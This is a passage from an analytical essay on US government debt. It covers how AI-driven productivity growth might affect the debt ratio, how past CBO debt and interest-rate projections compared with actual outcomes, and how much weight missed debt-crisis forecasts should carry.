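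It is also only slightly above the 2.2 percent average for the current business cycle, which began before the pandemic, so it isn't strong evidence of an AI boom. Earlier in the year, the president of the St. Louis Fed remarked in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* that AI was visible everywhere except in the aggregate productivity statistics. The third-quarter figures are slight evidence against that. Even if AI is responsible, it is unclear how long the faster growth will last.

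### A higher level or a higher growth rate

The Center for American Progress report gives the example of a factory where five workers make 10 widgets. AI lets them make 15, so productivity grows by 50 percent. If they keep making 15, productivity stays high but its growth falls back to zero. Bobby Kogan, who co-wrote the report, said in the Concord Coalition's *Deficit Dove Says The National Debt Matters More Than It Used To* that the internet raised productivity growth for roughly 10 to 15 years. He thinks AI is very unlikely to keep raising productivity indefinitely.

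Suppose debt is 100 percent of GDP, r and g are both 4 percent, and the government collects 18 percent of GDP in revenue and spends 20 percent, not counting interest. The debt ratio then rises by 2 points a year and reaches 160 percent after 30 years. Suppose instead that AI raises g to 5 percent, either for ten years, which leaves output permanently about 10 percent higher, or for all 30. The table shows the debt ratio after 30 years.

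| | Spending keeps pace with GDP | The same, but r rises as much as g | Spending in dollars stays as planned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No boost from AI | 160% | 160% | 160% |
| Faster growth for 10 years | 150% | 160% | 104% |
| Faster growth for 30 years | 127% | 160% | 54% |

In the first column, the ten-year boom delays the rise in debt by about five years, after which the ratio climbs by 2 points a year, just as before. Lasting growth does much more, although even then the ratio is still rising after 30 years. In the second column, higher interest rates cancel the whole benefit. (This exaggerates a little, because old bonds would keep their lower rates until they matured.)

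The last column weakens the report's claim that only a lasting rise in the growth rate can stabilize the debt. A one-time rise in output nearly does so if Congress doesn't raise dollar spending in response, because spending falls permanently from 20 to about 18 percent of GDP. Under the same assumption, 30 years of faster growth would reduce spending to 15 percent of GDP, which is hard to imagine. Yale's scenarios end in 2035, too early to show the difference between a temporary boom and a lasting one.

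### What could use up the gain

Interest rates may rise before productivity does. Austan Goolsbee of the Chicago Fed argues that people who expect a boom start spending at once (Axios, *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates*, 2026). Data center builders compete for contractors and equipment, and investors spend some of their gains from AI stocks. The central bank then needs higher rates to contain inflation.

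Janet Yellen and Jared Bernstein made a similar case in the New York Times on May 12, in reply to Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve that month and had argued that AI justified rate cuts. Semafor summarized their position as saying that AI might lower prices eventually but was making many things more expensive now. The evidence on whether AI has raised interest rates is mixed. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) noted in August that some economists attribute part of the recent rise in real rates to expected AI growth, while PIMCO found no consistent sign that rates had risen in response to AI developments.

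For longer horizons, CBO assumes that interest rates rise by about as much as productivity growth does. Dynan and her coauthors calculate that if rates did not rise at all, debt in 2056 would be lower by another 12 percent of GDP. Higher rates therefore offset almost a quarter of the debt reduction that faster productivity growth would otherwise bring.

Income may also move from workers to owners of capital, who pay lower taxes on it. The top federal tax rate on wages, which also bear payroll taxes, is 37 percent, compared with 21 percent on corporate profits and a top rate of 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains. In July the Budget Lab estimated that GDP growth of 3.3 percent a year, with a falling share going to labor, would raise an extra $216 billion of revenue in 2030, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion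 that year.

The July paper by Dynan and her coauthors shows how much this could matter over 30 years.

| Extra productivity growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Debt in 2056, share of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 175% |
| 0.5 points | everyone, in proportion to income | 136% |
| 0.5 points | the richest fifth | 126% |
| 1 point | the richest fifth, as owners of capital | 126% |
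| 1 point | the richest fifth, from both work and capital | 81% |

Greater inequality by itself helps the budget, because the richest fifth pay a higher average tax rate (25.9 percent, against 20.6 percent for all households). But if all the extra income goes to capital, at an assumed tax rate of only about 15 percent, doubling the growth boost leaves the debt no lower. That tax rate is a rough guess built from several others, so the 45-point difference between the last two rows is uncertain. It also depends on current tax law, which Congress can change.

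The table leaves out the cost of supporting people who lose their jobs, which Yale's Budget Lab estimated separately. If many workers leave the labor force and each receives about $5,500 a year, roughly what the government now spends per unemployed person, debt reaches 108 percent of GDP in 2035. If each receives $42,000, about the average value of retirement benefits, it reaches 112 percent. Both are lower than 118 percent, but the ratio keeps rising in both cases. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab, told Fortune that AI was unlikely to be an unlimited source of free money.

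In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) add two costs that the others leave out. AI might help people live longer, which would raise spending on Social Security and Medicare, and an AI arms race might raise defense spending. They estimate that an exceptional productivity boom could cut the annual deficit from about 6 to 2 percent of GDP within ten years, but that all the offsets together could cancel more than half of that improvement.

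None of these estimates accounts for the possibility that Congress would spend the gain or use it to cut taxes. As in 2001, Congress could act on a projection, before any gain appeared.

### If growth is much faster

People who expect AI to replace most human labor think it would raise growth by far more than half a point or a point. If AI can do research, it can improve itself and the machines that produce everything else, and the larger economy can pay for more research. Karger and his coauthors cite a 2024 paper by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that gives roughly even odds of "explosive" growth by 2100 if such AI is built. Some of the survey's respondents forecast growth well above 10 percent a year in the rapid scenario.

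At such rates the debt ratio would fall quickly. With 10 percent growth after inflation, 2 percent inflation and 5 percent interest on all the debt, the ratio would drop by about 3.5 percentage points in the first year, even with a primary deficit of 2.9 percent of GDP. The economist Dean Baker wrote on September 19 that nobody should worry about the debt if AI is about to transform the economy (Baker 2026, *The AI Bubble and Government Debt*).

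He also thinks nobody should worry if AI is a bubble. He puts AI investment at 1.6 percent of GDP and expects it to fall to almost nothing if the bubble bursts. That would free savings for the Treasury to borrow, though it would also cut tax revenue. His two cases omit the outcome most of the surveyed economists expect, which is that AI is useful and raises growth modestly.

Explosive growth would stabilise the debt if interest rates stayed near 5 percent, but investors who could earn very high returns by building data centers and robots would not lend to the government at that rate for long. Wages might also collapse, along with the income and payroll taxes that supply most federal revenue. Congress could respond by taxing capital more heavily, and such a rich economy would have plenty of capital to tax.

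The timing of growth is a harder problem. The AI experts in the survey expected growth of only 3.7 percent a year up to 2029, even assuming rapid AI progress. If explosive growth comes later than that, the Treasury will already have refinanced most of its low-interest debt at higher rates.

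## How official projections of debt and interest rates turned out

Most debt warnings claim both that the debt will reach a certain size and that a crisis will follow. CBO has usually treated these claims separately. In *The Long-Term Budget Outlook and Options*, CBO testimony to the Senate Budget Committee, Blum (1997) said that lenders would at some point lose confidence if the debt kept growing, but that "no one knows when that would occur". *Over the next decade, the U.S. Treasury will spend $20 trillion* (Pringle, 2026), an article about CBO's interest projections, quotes a similar admission, "I can't say for sure what is the deadline".

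The first claim is easier to test. CBO has published long-term projections since 1996, and many of the years they covered have now passed.

### Projected and actual debt

The projections rest on different assumptions about policy. The May 1996 projection that Blum presented kept taxes at a roughly constant share of GDP and let annual appropriations grow only with inflation after 2006. CBO's *Long-Term Budgetary Pressures and Policy Options* (1997) added a version in which appropriations eventually grow as fast as the economy. CBO thought this more realistic and used it for the base scenario in the 1998 edition.

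Later projections follow current law much more closely. Orszag (2007), in *The Long-Term Budget Outlook*, assumed that the 2001 and 2003 tax cuts would expire after 2010 and the alternative minimum tax, which Congress had not indexed to inflation, would reach more and more people. CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook* (2010) did the same. Both reports also included an alternative path in which Congress extended the tax cuts and made other widely expected changes. CBO's *The 2017 Long-Term Budget Outlook* (2017) also used current law. According to Bixby (2021), in *Debt Doubles GDP in 30 Years Under New CBO Projection*, so did the 2021 outlook, which assumed that the 2017 tax cuts for individuals would expire in 2025.

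| Projection | Assumption | Year | Projected debt ratio | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 1996 | appropriations grow with inflation | 2025 | 124% | 99% |
| March 1997 | appropriations grow with inflation | 2025 | 80% | 99% |
| March 1997 | appropriations grow with the economy | 2025 | 97% | 99% |
| May 1998 | appropriations grow with the economy | 2020 | 17% | about 100% |
| December 2007 | current law | 2025 | below the 2007 level of about 35% | 99% |
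| June 2010 | current law | 2025 | below 80% | 99% |
| June 2010 | tax cuts extended | 2025 | more than 109% | 99% |
| March 2017 | current law | 2025 | below 89% | 99% |
| March 2021 | current law | 2025 | a little over 100% | 99% |
| February 2026 | current law | 2026 | 101% | about 101% |

(Some entries are limits because CBO's summaries do not give a figure for every year. In 2007, for example, CBO expected the ratio to fall until 2026. The last row is hardly a test, since CBO made the projection less than eight months before the fiscal year ended.)

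The most accurate projection in the table is CBO's from March 1997. It came within 2 points of the 2025 debt ratio and put that year's GDP at $27.7 trillion, when the actual figure was roughly $30 trillion. But much of this accuracy was luck, because the projected and actual debt paths happened to cross in 2025. The same projection had debt at 75 percent of GDP in 2020, when it was already about 100 percent. By 2025 the projected ratio was rising by more than 5 points a year, toward 125 percent in 2030, while the actual ratio had been flat for five years. CBO now expects 108 percent in 2030.

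CBO made its least accurate projection only 14 months later. Strong growth, a surge in tax receipts and the 1997 budget laws had turned a projected deficit into a projected surplus, and CBO cut its projection of the 2020 debt ratio from 75 to 17 percent. It warned that the economy and the budget seemed to be in "an extraordinarily fortunate period" and that readers should treat any projection based on recent experience with extra caution. The new projection used better information about the current budget but was far less accurate than the earlier one, as was the surplus projection of January 2001.

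Every current-law projection from 2007 to 2017 was too low. The alternative path of 2010 is a fairer test of CBO's economics, because Congress did extend most of the tax cuts. On that path, debt would reach 87 percent of GDP in 2020, more than 109 percent in 2025 and 185 percent in 2035. Actual debt was 79 percent in 2019, a little below the path before the pandemic. By 2025 it was at least 10 points below, even with the pandemic borrowing. CBO now projects about 118 percent for 2035, which is much closer to the 80 percent on the 2010 current-law path than to 185 percent.

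Projections have sometimes improved. In March 2021 CBO expected debt of about 200 percent of GDP in 2051. According to CRFB, CBO now projects that the ratio that year will be double its pre-pandemic level, which would be about 158 percent. The projection improved substantially even though Congress passed a $1.9 trillion relief law and a $3.4 trillion tax law over that period and interest rates rose sharply.

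### New laws and emergencies

The debt ratio rose by 64 percentage points between 2007 and 2025, including 35 in the five years to 2012 and 21 in 2020. It rose by only 8 points in the other twelve years combined. CBO had instead projected a slow climb that would begin when the baby boomers retired and then steepen.

Dynan and Elmendorf (2025), in *Putting US Fiscal Policy on a Sustainable Path*, compared CBO's projections from 2007, 2013, 2020 and 2025. They attribute the jump in debt since 2007 to two large tax cuts, two major recessions and Congress's responses to those recessions. Ageing had no larger effect than CBO expected, and health spending had a smaller effect than expected.

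The first of those tax cuts shows how much depends on the choice of baseline. In January 2013 Congress made most of the 2001 and 2003 tax cuts permanent but let rates rise for people with high incomes. The White House counted the law as deficit reduction, because most politicians had never expected the tax cuts to expire for everyone. CBO's baseline, however, had assumed that they would. Edelberg (2024), in *Fiscal sustainability*, shows that CBO's projection of the debt ratio after 30 years rose by roughly 50 percentage points once the law passed, even though nothing about the economy had changed.

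Baselines built on current law also tend to leave out borrowing because CBO does not try to predict recessions far in advance, or the relief laws that Congress passes in response. Recessions are hard to predict even when they are close. *Hindsight is 20/20*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, recounts that on September 9, 2008, six days before Lehman Brothers failed, CBO still expected the economy to keep growing through 2009.

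The other reason is that current law usually implies that spending on everything except health care, Social Security and interest will shrink as a share of GDP. In the 2010 current-law projection, this spending fell to its lowest share since before the Second World War, while revenue rose to 23 percent of GDP. Revenue in 2025 was about 17 percent. Dynan and Elmendorf point out that CBO's 2025 projection also shows this spending falling, from about 9 percent of GDP to 7 percent by 2055. The lowest share since 1962 is 8.3 percent. If Congress prevents the decline, as it has before, debt will exceed the current baseline too.

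Edelberg also found that CBO's outlooks of 2009, 2014, 2018 and 2023 all show a similar rise in the debt ratio over the 25 years after 2023, though they start from very different levels. Emergencies and tax cuts have raised the starting level, while most of the expected rise is still in the future.

### Health care cost less than expected

Health costs were central to the entitlement warnings. From 1975 to the mid-2000s, Medicare's cost per enrollee grew 2.4 percentage points a year faster than GDP per person, after adjusting for the ages of enrollees. Orszag told Congress in 2007 that this gap mattered more for the budget than ageing did. CBO assumed the gap would narrow over time even without new laws, and it narrowed faster than expected.

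In the 2007 projection, Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid would together cost 14.2 percent of GDP in 2030. CBO now expects them to cost 14.1 percent in 2056, about a quarter of a century later, according to American Action Forum's *CBO Projects Troubling Long-Term Budget Outlook*. The newer figure also includes children's health insurance and the insurance subsidies that Congress created in 2010.

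The 1997 projection had Medicare and Medicaid costing 9 percent of GDP in 2025, but federal health programs actually cost about 6 percent. CBO had assumed that growth in costs per person would slow substantially by 2020. It called this assumption possibly optimistic, since no policy then in place would bring about the slowdown, but the assumption proved too pessimistic.

If the gap between projected and actual health spending grew steadily from zero in 2005 to 3 percent of GDP in 2025, it reduced borrowing over those 20 years by about 30 percent of GDP, excluding interest savings. This helps explain why the 1997 figure was accurate. Tax cuts, wars, recessions and the pandemic added far more debt than CBO had allowed for, but lower-than-expected health spending and interest rates offset much of it.

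### CBO's own evaluations

CBO regularly checks its shorter-term projections, and its 2019 evaluation covers the deficit and debt projections it had made each spring since 1984. The evaluation leaves out the effects of later legislation, so the remaining errors come only from misjudging the economy or technical matters such as how much tax people pay on a given income. The table gives the errors as percentages of GDP.

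| | Average error, next fiscal year | Average error, five years ahead | Typical size, next fiscal year | Typical size, five years ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deficit | 0.2 too high | 0.1 too low | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Debt | 0.3 too high | 0.6 too low | 1.7 | 7.1 |

In the first two columns, overestimates and underestimates cancel out, and the results show almost no bias in either direction. The last two columns measure the size of the errors regardless of direction. An error of 7 points in the debt ratio after only five years is large. Errors in debt accumulate because each year's error in the projected deficit stays in the total.

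The average errors are also small because larger errors offset each other. CBO has overestimated revenue five years ahead by an average of 5.6 percent, according to its *Accuracy of Projections*. An earlier CBO evaluation found that its spending projections at the same horizon were too high in 20 of 28 years, by 3 percent on average. It also found that CBO had projected interest costs poorly because it expected much higher rates.

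In a newer evaluation, which runs to 2023, CBO found that its deficit and longer-term debt projections have tended to be too high. The inflation of 2021 to 2023 probably contributed, since it raised GDP far above projections. Apart from the effects of new laws, then, CBO has if anything been slightly too pessimistic. Debt exceeded its current-law projections mainly because Congress changed the law.

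Projections for a single year can still be far off. The fiscal 2023 deficit was $1 trillion larger than CBO had projected, not counting a canceled plan to forgive student loans. That error equaled 3.9 percent of GDP, more than three times the usual size, and higher interest costs explain about a fifth of it. CBO (2026) reported an error of only 0.3 percent of GDP for fiscal 2025.

### Interest rates, first too high and then too low

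For most of the 2010s, CBO expected interest rates to return to roughly their earlier levels within a few years. In early 2011 it projected that the 10-year Treasury yield would average more than 5 percent from 2017 to 2021, but the yield averaged 1.9 percent. In 2017 CBO still gave rising interest rates as the main reason interest costs would grow.

It lowered its projections year after year until early 2021. Rates then rose.

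| Projection made | Period | Projected 10-year yield | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2011 | 2017–2021 | more than 5% | 1.9% |
| Early 2021 | 2024 | 1.8% | 4.2% |
| Early 2021 | 2026 | 2.5% | 5.07% on December 3 |
| Early 2025 | 2026 | 3.9% | 5.07% on December 3 |
| February 2026 | 2026 | 4.1% | 5.07% on December 3 |

The last three rows exaggerate the error because they compare a projected average for the year with the yield on one day. The yield was near 4 percent in February, so the average for 2026 will probably be about half a point above the latest projection, not a full point. The full-point gap matters more for later years. In February, CBO projected a yield of 4.3 percent from 2028 to 2031 and 4.4 percent after that (Ma 2026, *Here's how much worse U.S. debt could get as Treasury yields surge*). If yields stay above 5 percent, these projections are too low.

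CBO's interest-rate projections were too high for a decade and then too low for several years. Forecasters usually assume that rates will move gradually toward a normal level, which they estimate partly from recent experience. This works poorly when the normal level is changing. CBO stopped expecting a return to higher rates just before rates rose. This is a reason to be careful with the current projections in both directions, because raising them after a year like 2026 could repeat the mistake of 2021 in reverse.

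### Where the reasoning failed

Debt arrived earlier than CBO projected in 1997, but the interest bill did not.

| 2020 | Projected in 1997 | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debt, share of GDP | 75% | about 100% |
| Net interest, share of GDP | 4% | 1.6% |
| Interest as a share of debt | about 5% | 1.6% |

The 1997 projection was right that the government would borrow heavily, but it underestimated how much. Primary deficits averaged 4.6 percent of GDP from 2008 to 2024 by Dynan and Elmendorf's count, roughly twice what the projection implies. The interest rates it assumed were too high. If the government had paid 5 percent on its actual debt, interest would have cost about 5 percent of GDP in 2020, three times the real figure.

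A debt spiral depends mostly on that assumption. In CBO's fuller version of the 1997 simulation, which works much like GAO's, income per person is falling by the 2030s. In reality, the forces holding interest rates down until 2021 were much stronger than any upward pressure from the debt. From 2008 to 2024, the average interest rate on the debt was 1.8 percentage points below the growth rate.

A 1997 forecast that debt would be about 100 percent of GDP in 2025 would therefore have been right, but it would have been very little help in predicting whether lenders would object. The same is true of Burman's 2010 debt forecast. Forecasters who used the debt ratio to predict when a crisis would come were relying on a link between debt and interest costs that broke down for more than a decade.

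The link has partly returned. In 2025 net interest cost 3.2 percent of GDP, compared with 5 percent in the 1997 projection for that year. According to the House Budget Committee (2026), net interest took 9 percent of federal revenue in 2021 and is on course to take 26 percent in 2036. These costs no longer depend on a forecast of higher rates, because rates have already risen again.

### One percentage point more

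In September 2026 CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, responded to a question about the effect of higher interest rates from Senator Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Senate Budget Committee. If rates gradually rose to 1 percentage point above those in the February baseline, debt would reach 222 percent of GDP in 2056 instead of 175 percent. That difference is larger than the one between the baseline and Auerbach and Gale's projection.

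The deficit in 2056 would be 14 percent of GDP instead of 9.1 percent, and almost all of the increase would be interest. Interest would cost about 11.4 percent of GDP, or around 60 percent of the revenue CBO projects for that year. Swagel added that the larger debt would push rates up further, beyond the assumed percentage point. The Senate Budget Committee's *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections* (2026), a press release from Merkley's staff, puts the additional debt at $39 trillion.

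The effect of higher rates on debt builds slowly. In a second analysis, published on October 8, CBO looked only as far as 2036. Debt that year would be 120 percent of GDP in the baseline, 124 percent if rates averaged half a percentage point higher, and 133 percent if they averaged 1.5 points higher, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Finds Rising Rates Could Explode the Debt* (2026). Even the larger rate increase would therefore add only 13 percent of GDP to the debt in the first decade. Most of the increase comes later, once the higher rate applies to nearly all of a much larger debt.

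Merkley's staff call the high-rate scenario increasingly likely because the 10-year yield was already about a point above the projection when CBO replied. For the scenario to come true, the yield would have to stay that far above the projection for decades, and it has moved by more than half a point within single months this year. But a one-point error is small by historical standards. CBO's 2011 projection was three points too high. A similar error today would also have a larger effect, because one point of interest costs 1 percent of GDP a year when debt equals GDP, compared with about a third of that in 2007.

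CBO's 2023 exercise with drifting interest rates showed that lower rates would reduce projected debt by nearly as much as higher rates would increase it. The 175 percent figure is therefore best read as the middle of a very wide range. Even the bottom of that range is well above today's ratio, unless rates fall a long way or Congress acts.

None of these figures includes a crisis. In its 1997 simulations, CBO deliberately assumed that foreigners would keep lending however large the debt became, which rules out a sudden loss of confidence. The damage in the 2026 scenario is also gradual, leaving the economy 3 percent smaller than in the baseline after 30 years. Edelberg reports a similar result from the 2023 exercise, in which 50 extra points of debt reduced the growth of income per person over 30 years from 47 to 43 percent.

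## What a missed deadline shows about a forecast

CBO's projections of interest rates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but the dated forecasts of a crisis erred only by predicting one too soon, since investors were still lending when the date came. Skeptics conclude that the forecasters misunderstand government debt, while the forecasters usually reply that they were early.

### The argument from the track record

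Robert Driskill, an economist at Vanderbilt University, sets out the skeptics' case in *It is STILL time for Washington to put away its debt obsession* (2024), which lists what he considers false alarms about government debt from about 1980 onward. Over that period, debt rose from about 30 to 100 percent of GDP, while the real yield on 10-year Treasury securities fell from about 7 to 2 percent.

The list shows that earlier forecasters failed. To conclude that there is no danger now, Driskill also needs premises about the present, most importantly that investors would see a default coming. Like Gokhale and Smetters, he reasons that nobody would buy the bonds today if they knew a default was coming. Gokhale and Smetters conclude that investors are counting on Congress to act in time. Driskill accepts that this may be so, but says that in that case the people issuing warnings should admit that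 what they fear is sudden tax increases and spending cuts.

Investors' expectations are also forecasts, and they can be badly wrong. In March 2022, Mankiw noted in *Government Debt and Capital Accumulation in an Era of Low Interest Rates* that inflation-protected Treasury securities of every maturity, even 30 years, yielded less than zero. He took this as a sign that low real rates would probably last for decades. The 10-year real yield was above 1.5 percent by that autumn and 2.93 percent in December 2026.

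Driskill also argues that the bond market is calm and that the economy's growth rate will exceed the interest rate on the debt. Both premises have weakened since he wrote. Real yields were then "below or close to 2%" and have since risen by about a point. CBO was projecting that real interest rates would average 1.2 percent over 30 years and real growth 1.7 percent, with the interest rate still slightly below the growth rate in 2054. It now projects that the interest rate will exceed the growth rate by 2031. The historical studies Driskill cites support him, putting average US growth 0.9 to 1.5 points above the interest rate, in one case going back to 1792. But he also mentions a study that found the interest rate has exceeded the growth rate since 1974, after removing the effects of surprise inflation and official limits on interest rates.

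Driskill's list makes the track record of debt-crisis forecasts look worse than it is, because many of the warnings on it could not have been proved wrong. Walter Mondale said in 1984 that taxes would have to go up. The financier Steven Rattner said in 2018 that he worried both that markets would react to the debt and that they wouldn't. Jerome Powell, as chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the fiscal path unsustainable without saying when it would end. Forecasts with a date did fail, including *Bankruptcy 1995* and Bowles's two-year warning, but they make up a small part of the list.

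### When "early" is a fair defense

Burman states the forecasters' defense most bluntly: "a delayed fiscal doomsday is still doomsday—but worse." The same rise in interest rates costs the government twice as much once the debt ratio has doubled.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied this kind of reply. Starting in the 1980s, he collected about 28,000 predictions from several hundred experts on politics and economics. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which introduces a 2011 essay by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, says that many of the experts had difficulty beating a random guess. In some of the studies, Tetlock went back to the experts once the outcome was known. Those who had been 80 percent sure were right only about half the time, but few concluded they had misunderstood the situation. Some said their prediction had almost come true, and others said they were merely "off on timing".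 Experts who had been right rarely volunteered that they had almost been wrong. This one-sidedness makes the timing defense suspicious, since a forecaster who may always claim more time can never be proved wrong.

The defense that a forecast was early rather than wrong is sometimes fair, depending partly on whether the process that was supposed to cause the crisis is still under way. In most debt warnings, borrowing raises interest costs, and rising interest costs frighten lenders. But between 1991 and 2021, debt doubled as a share of GDP while interest costs fell by about half, so the first step did not happen. A forecaster who said in 2019 that the warnings of 2011 had only been early had little evidence for it. Interest costs have since doubled as a share of GDP, which makes the same claim more plausible now.

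The size of the delay also matters. The Penn Wharton Budget Model made a modest correction, moving a date that was 20 years away by about five years. Bowles predicted a crisis in two years, and it is now almost 14 years late. Anyone who sold Treasury securities because of his forecast lost money, and would lose more by continuing to wait for the crisis.

The most useful thing a forecaster can do is name in advance the date after which the forecast should be considered wrong rather than early. Brad Setser did this in 2006, when he wrote that his forecast would be wrong if the system of foreign lending lasted through 2008. Forecasters who will not name such a date cannot really claim to have been early, because they never said how late the crisis could come before their forecast was wrong.

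### Stein's law and Dornbusch's remark

People who defend late forecasts often quote Herbert Stein, President Nixon's chief economic adviser, who said that if something cannot go on forever, it will stop. Wolfers (2026), in *If Something Cannot Go On Forever, It Will Stop*, concedes that this is "a bit tautological", and adds that economists are much better at saying that a trend can't continue than at explaining how it will end. Wolfers describes three possible endings for the deficit: Congress acts gradually, Congress acts in a panic, or lenders refuse to lend. Any of these would satisfy Stein's law and could happen in any year. Stein meant the law partly to reassure people who thought that an unsustainable trade deficit required immediate action.

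Rudiger Dornbusch, an economist at MIT, said of Mexico's 1994 currency crisis that a crisis takes much longer to arrive than you think, and then happens much faster than you would have thought. In Mexico, he said, "It took forever and then it took a night." This describes many crises well, but it leaves out the countries where forecasters expected a crisis and none came, so it cannot show that a long delay usually ends in one. Forecasters also can't use it to correct a date, because if they added five years, the remark would apply to the new date as well.

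There is a reason to take Dornbusch seriously even so. Driskill recommends "watchful waiting", which means preparing budget plans now and using them if interest rates signal trouble. That works only if the signal comes well before the crisis. In a 1995 paper, Ball and Mankiw argued that it might not. Investors' confidence depends partly on what they think other investors will do, so they could flee at a seemingly arbitrary moment, as they fled stocks in October 1987. Laurence Ball and Gregory Mankiw said it was impossible to know whether such a "hard landing" was "around the corner or still far off". They nevertheless thought it might be the best reason to reduce deficits, because the effects that economists could measure were moderate. (They also cited a projection that US debt would be five times national income by 2025 if benefit programs didn't change. It was about equal to GDP.)

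### What 34 quiet years show

How much should the missed deadlines change anyone's mind? Suppose a crisis has the same probability in every year that begins without one. This probability is called the hazard rate, and if it is h:

**chance of n years without a crisis = (1 − h)ⁿ**

The 34 years from 1993 to 2026 passed without a crisis. If the chance of a crisis in any given year is 10 percent, the probability of that outcome is 0.9 to the 34th power, or about 3 percent. If the yearly chance is 1 percent, the probability is about 71 percent, or about 26 times as high. Someone who thought in 1992 that the two rates were equally likely should now give the 10 percent rate a probability of about 1 in 26.

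Most people would consider more than two rates, so the table gives four, each with a starting probability of 25 percent. It shows how those probabilities change with the years that pass without a crisis.

| Hazard rate | Chance of 34 quiet years | Confidence in this rate afterward | Chance of a crisis in the next 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3% | 2% | 96% |
| 5% | 17% | 12% | 79% |
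| 2% | 50% | 36% | 45% |
| 1% | 71% | 50% | 26% |

The track record is very strong evidence against people who always think a crisis is close. If a forecaster had given even odds of a crisis in each of the 17 two-year periods since 1992, and those odds had been right, the chance of no crisis in all that time would have been 1 in 131,072.

The quiet years are much weaker evidence about the risks that careful economists discuss. They barely help distinguish an annual hazard rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent, although over the next 30 years the first means a 26 percent chance of a crisis and the second 45 percent. Averaged over all four rates, the chance of a crisis within 30 years falls from 61 percent to 41 percent once the quiet years are taken into account. The exact figure depends on the starting assumptions. Including a rate of 0.1 percent would lower it, and I see no way to choose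 those assumptions from American data alone.

The calculation also counts every year as an equally good test. Keeping lenders' confidence was easy in 1998, when the government was repaying debt, and harder in 2008 and 2020, when it had to borrow enormous sums from frightened investors. Their willingness to lend in those two years should count for more.

### If the danger starts only at high debt

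A bigger problem is that the hazard rate has probably not been constant. Debt was about 32 percent of GDP in 2001 and is about 101 percent now. Suppose there is no risk of a crisis until debt reaches some threshold, and the hazard rate above it is either 10 percent or 1 percent. Then only the years above the threshold help to decide between the two rates.

| Threshold | Years at or above it, 1993–2026 | Chance of no crisis at 10% | Chance of no crisis at 1% | Even odds on the 10% rate become |
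| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34 | 3% | 71% | 4% |
| 70% of GDP | 15 | 21% | 86% | 19% |
| 95% of GDP | 7 | 48% | 93% | 34% |
| 120% of GDP | 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

If the threshold for a crisis is debt of 95 percent of GDP, only the years since 2020 test the forecast, and seven years without a crisis are weak evidence against it. Those years are no evidence against a forecast with a threshold of 120 percent, because someone who expected a crisis above that level would also have expected the calm that occurred. CRFB's *New Paper Estimates Upper Limit on Debt* describes a model in which the government can carry debt of just 120 percent of GDP if it is equally likely to tighten the budget through spending cuts or tax increases. CBO expects the United States to reach that ratio in 2036.

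Forecasters can use this argument to defend almost any forecast, which is a reason to be wary of it. In 2010 Burman suggested debt of 60 percent of GDP as a rough guide to when it becomes dangerous, and politicians soon preferred 90 percent. The Penn Wharton estimates are 200 and 210 percent. These figures come from different people using different methods, so the higher ones are not simply earlier thresholds revised upward. But debt has passed the lower figures without a crisis, and a forecaster should get credit for a threshold only if they named it in advance.

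A sharp threshold is probably unrealistic. Wolfers thinks the system becomes more fragile as debt grows, because the same scare among lenders does more damage. The government refinances about a third of its debt every year, or roughly $10 trillion. If nervous lenders demanded 3 extra percentage points, interest costs would rise by about $300 billion in the first year, or nearly 1 percent of GDP. In 2007, the same increase on a third of the debt would have cost about $50 billion, or a third of 1 percent of GDP. On this view, the years without a crisis are evidence about today's risk, but older years are weaker evidence than recent ones.

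### A gamble that usually succeeds

Even a correct estimate of the risk would not settle whether borrowing so much was prudent. In *The Deficit Gamble*, Ball, Elmendorf and Mankiw (1998) asked what happens if a government runs deficits for a while and then rolls over the debt forever, a question Blanchard also took up later. US growth had exceeded the interest rate on government debt by an average of about 1.5 percentage points since 1872. At that pace, rolled-over debt halves relative to GDP in a little under 50 years. Ball and his coauthors concluded that the policy would succeed with high probability, and that when it did, it could make every generation better off, because the first would get a tax cut that no later generation had to pay for.

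The gamble can also fail if growth is poor for so long that the rising debt ratio forces the government to raise taxes or default. According to Driskill, Ball and colleagues ran simulations in which this happened at a debt ratio of 100 or 150 percent, but acknowledged that theory gave no basis for choosing a level. Years of slow growth would already have made people poorer, so each dollar of extra tax would hurt them more. Marginal Revolution's *The Deficit Gamble* (2004) quotes the paper's judgment that a deficit is imprudent for this reason, although its effects are benign "in most possible outcomes". The paper also suggests that Ronald Reagan's optimism may explain his willingness to take the bet.

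Mankiw later compared the policy to canceling fire insurance. Suppose 1,000 homeowners each own a $500,000 house that has a 0.3 percent chance of burning down each year. Insurance costs $1,500 a year, exactly the average loss. If they all cancel it, after 34 years about 900 have had no fire and have saved $51,000 each. The other 100 or so have lost their houses. The savings of the 900 don't show that canceling was wise, because most homeowners would have come out ahead whether it was wise or not.

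The United States has probably been luckier than the average case in "The Deficit Gamble" (1998), since interest rates were unusually low for most of the period. But its policy has also been riskier. "The Deficit Gamble" studied temporary deficits, after which the government borrows only to roll over the debt. The US government has run a primary deficit in nearly every year since 2002 and keeps adding new debt. The paper's high probability of success therefore does not apply to current policy.

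The paper helps explain how Elmendorf can write in 2026, with Dynan, that investors will probably absorb the debt without trouble in any given year, but that the risk of a crisis is still a reason to act. A small chance of a large loss can justify a precaution that usually turns out to have been unnecessary.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A forecast can also turn out wrong because people acted on the warning. If an engineer says that a bridge will collapse within a year and the city repairs it, nobody blames the engineer when it stays up. Economists sometimes defend missed debt forecasts the same way. In both cases, the repair has to come after the warning and be large enough to matter, and there should be some sign of trouble before the repair.

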